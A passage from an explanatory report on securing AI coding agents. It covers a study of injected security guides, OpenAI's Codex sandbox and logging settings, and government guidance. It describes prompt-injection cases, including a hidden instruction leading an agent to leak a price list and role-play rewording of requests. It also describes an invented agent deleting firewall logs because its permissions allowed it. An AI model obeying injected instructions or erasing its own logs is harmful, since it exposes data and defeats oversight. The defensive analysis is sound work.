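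*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on instructions instead. A model turns examples of known attacks into a security guide of up to 10,000 characters, which the harness adds to the system prompt. The researchers then gave agents running on six models openly harmful requests and measured how often the agents carried them out.

| Instructions added | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|
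| None | 67.4% |
| One guide for all types of attack | 43.6% |
| A guide for a group of related attacks | 36.2% |
| A guide for the exact type of attack | 14.5% |

The last figure is the most impressive but the least relevant to a general-purpose agent, because the agent's operator rarely knows which attack to expect. The general guide helped, but agents using it still carried out more than two in five harmful requests. A second version, based on recorded failures, lowered the rate slightly to 40.1 percent, but the rate rose to 47.8 percent when the researchers reworded the requests as role play.

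The guides based on known attacks caused unnecessary refusals on only about 0.14 percent of 731 ordinary programming tasks. But Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents could still complete those tasks, which matters because some of the apparent protection came from failed attempts instead of refusals. With the second general guide, one model refused only 0.1 percent of the harmful requests but failed to complete 92.5 percent of them. If the guide makes the model worse at running commands in general, it could harm legitimate work too.

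These results can't be compared directly with CapScope's, because the harmful requests came openly from the user rather than from text hidden in a repository. The guides are easy to add, but like other written instructions, they can't enforce a limit.

### How OpenAI manages its own agents

A company also has to keep its employees from switching off the limits. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes OpenAI's settings for its own staff. Administrators can set requirements that users can't override, and can vary them by team to test different configurations.

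OpenAI's requirements say Codex must run in its read-only or workspace-writing sandbox, not with full access. The agent can reach approved websites, can't reach blocked ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live sites. Command rules let it work outside the sandbox without approval to view pull requests and inspect running services, because these actions don't change anything.

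Codex's own login credentials stay in the operating system's password store, and employees can use Codex only through the company's ChatGPT workspace. In OpenAI's published examples, the sandbox and network limits are in a file users can't override, while the credential and logging settings are in an ordinary configuration file. OpenAI doesn't say whether employees can change the credential and logging settings.

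OpenAI does not report how many incidents these settings prevented. Its account is still a useful model for other companies, particularly because administrators set the limits once instead of relying on each employee to choose them.

### What a useful log records

Ordinary security logs record that a program started, a file changed or a connection opened. OpenAI points out that they don't record why the agent took the action. Codex can also log the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of tool servers and the network connections that its proxy allowed or blocked.

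To investigate an incident, a security team needs to be able to answer several questions from the log:

- Which agent acted, for which user and with which credential?
- What did the user ask for?
- What had the agent read before it acted?
- What exactly did it do, and who or what approved it?
- What changed as a result?

At OpenAI, an alert from ordinary security software starts an investigation. A separate AI agent then reads the Codex logs and assesses for the security team whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. This saves time, but the logs may contain hostile text that misled the first agent, so the investigating agent also needs protection from prompt injection.

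Anthropic warned that a log of tool calls alone may not reveal an injection. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent copy a price list into a shared folder that a supplier can open. The log would show the company's own agent using a valid token to copy a file to a permitted location.

The log is more useful if it also includes what the agent read. An investigator might then find the hidden instruction logged just before the copy, and see that the user never asked the agent to share the price list. But someone first has to suspect a problem. If the user pasted in the attacker's prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, even the original request would match the action.

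Detailed logs are also a risk, because they may contain passwords and confidential documents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find the important entries. A company has to decide who can read the logs and how long to keep them.

The agent must not be able to change or delete its own log. In another of the agencies' invented examples, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. For an agent on a user's own computer, this means sending the log to another machine as the agent works.

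### What governments advise

The agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, recommends precautions but does not legally require them. A disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice. Privacy laws and industry-specific rules may separately require some of the same precautions.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organizations:

- use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data
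- never give an agent broad or unrestricted access
- give each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done
- check permissions at every request, because an approval from the start of a session may no longer be valid
- require a person's approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse

Current practice often falls far short of this advice. For example, a coding agent that runs with a developer's full rights has broad access. The agencies advise organizations to prioritize reversibility and limiting damage over efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

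Requiring approval is also weaker protection than it sounds, as the tests of approval prompts showed. The agencies' advice partly avoids approval fatigue by reserving approval for serious actions and having the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organizations to have ways to interrupt or halt an agent while it is working.

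NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published a draft concept paper about a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST (2026) asked the public how organizations should identify agents, authorize and audit their actions, and limit prompt injection. The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

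NIST has since released a summary of the comments but no guideline. The NCCoE is still requesting feedback through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". In the meantime, NIST recommends that companies start with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many services use to give an app limited access to an account without giving it the user's password.
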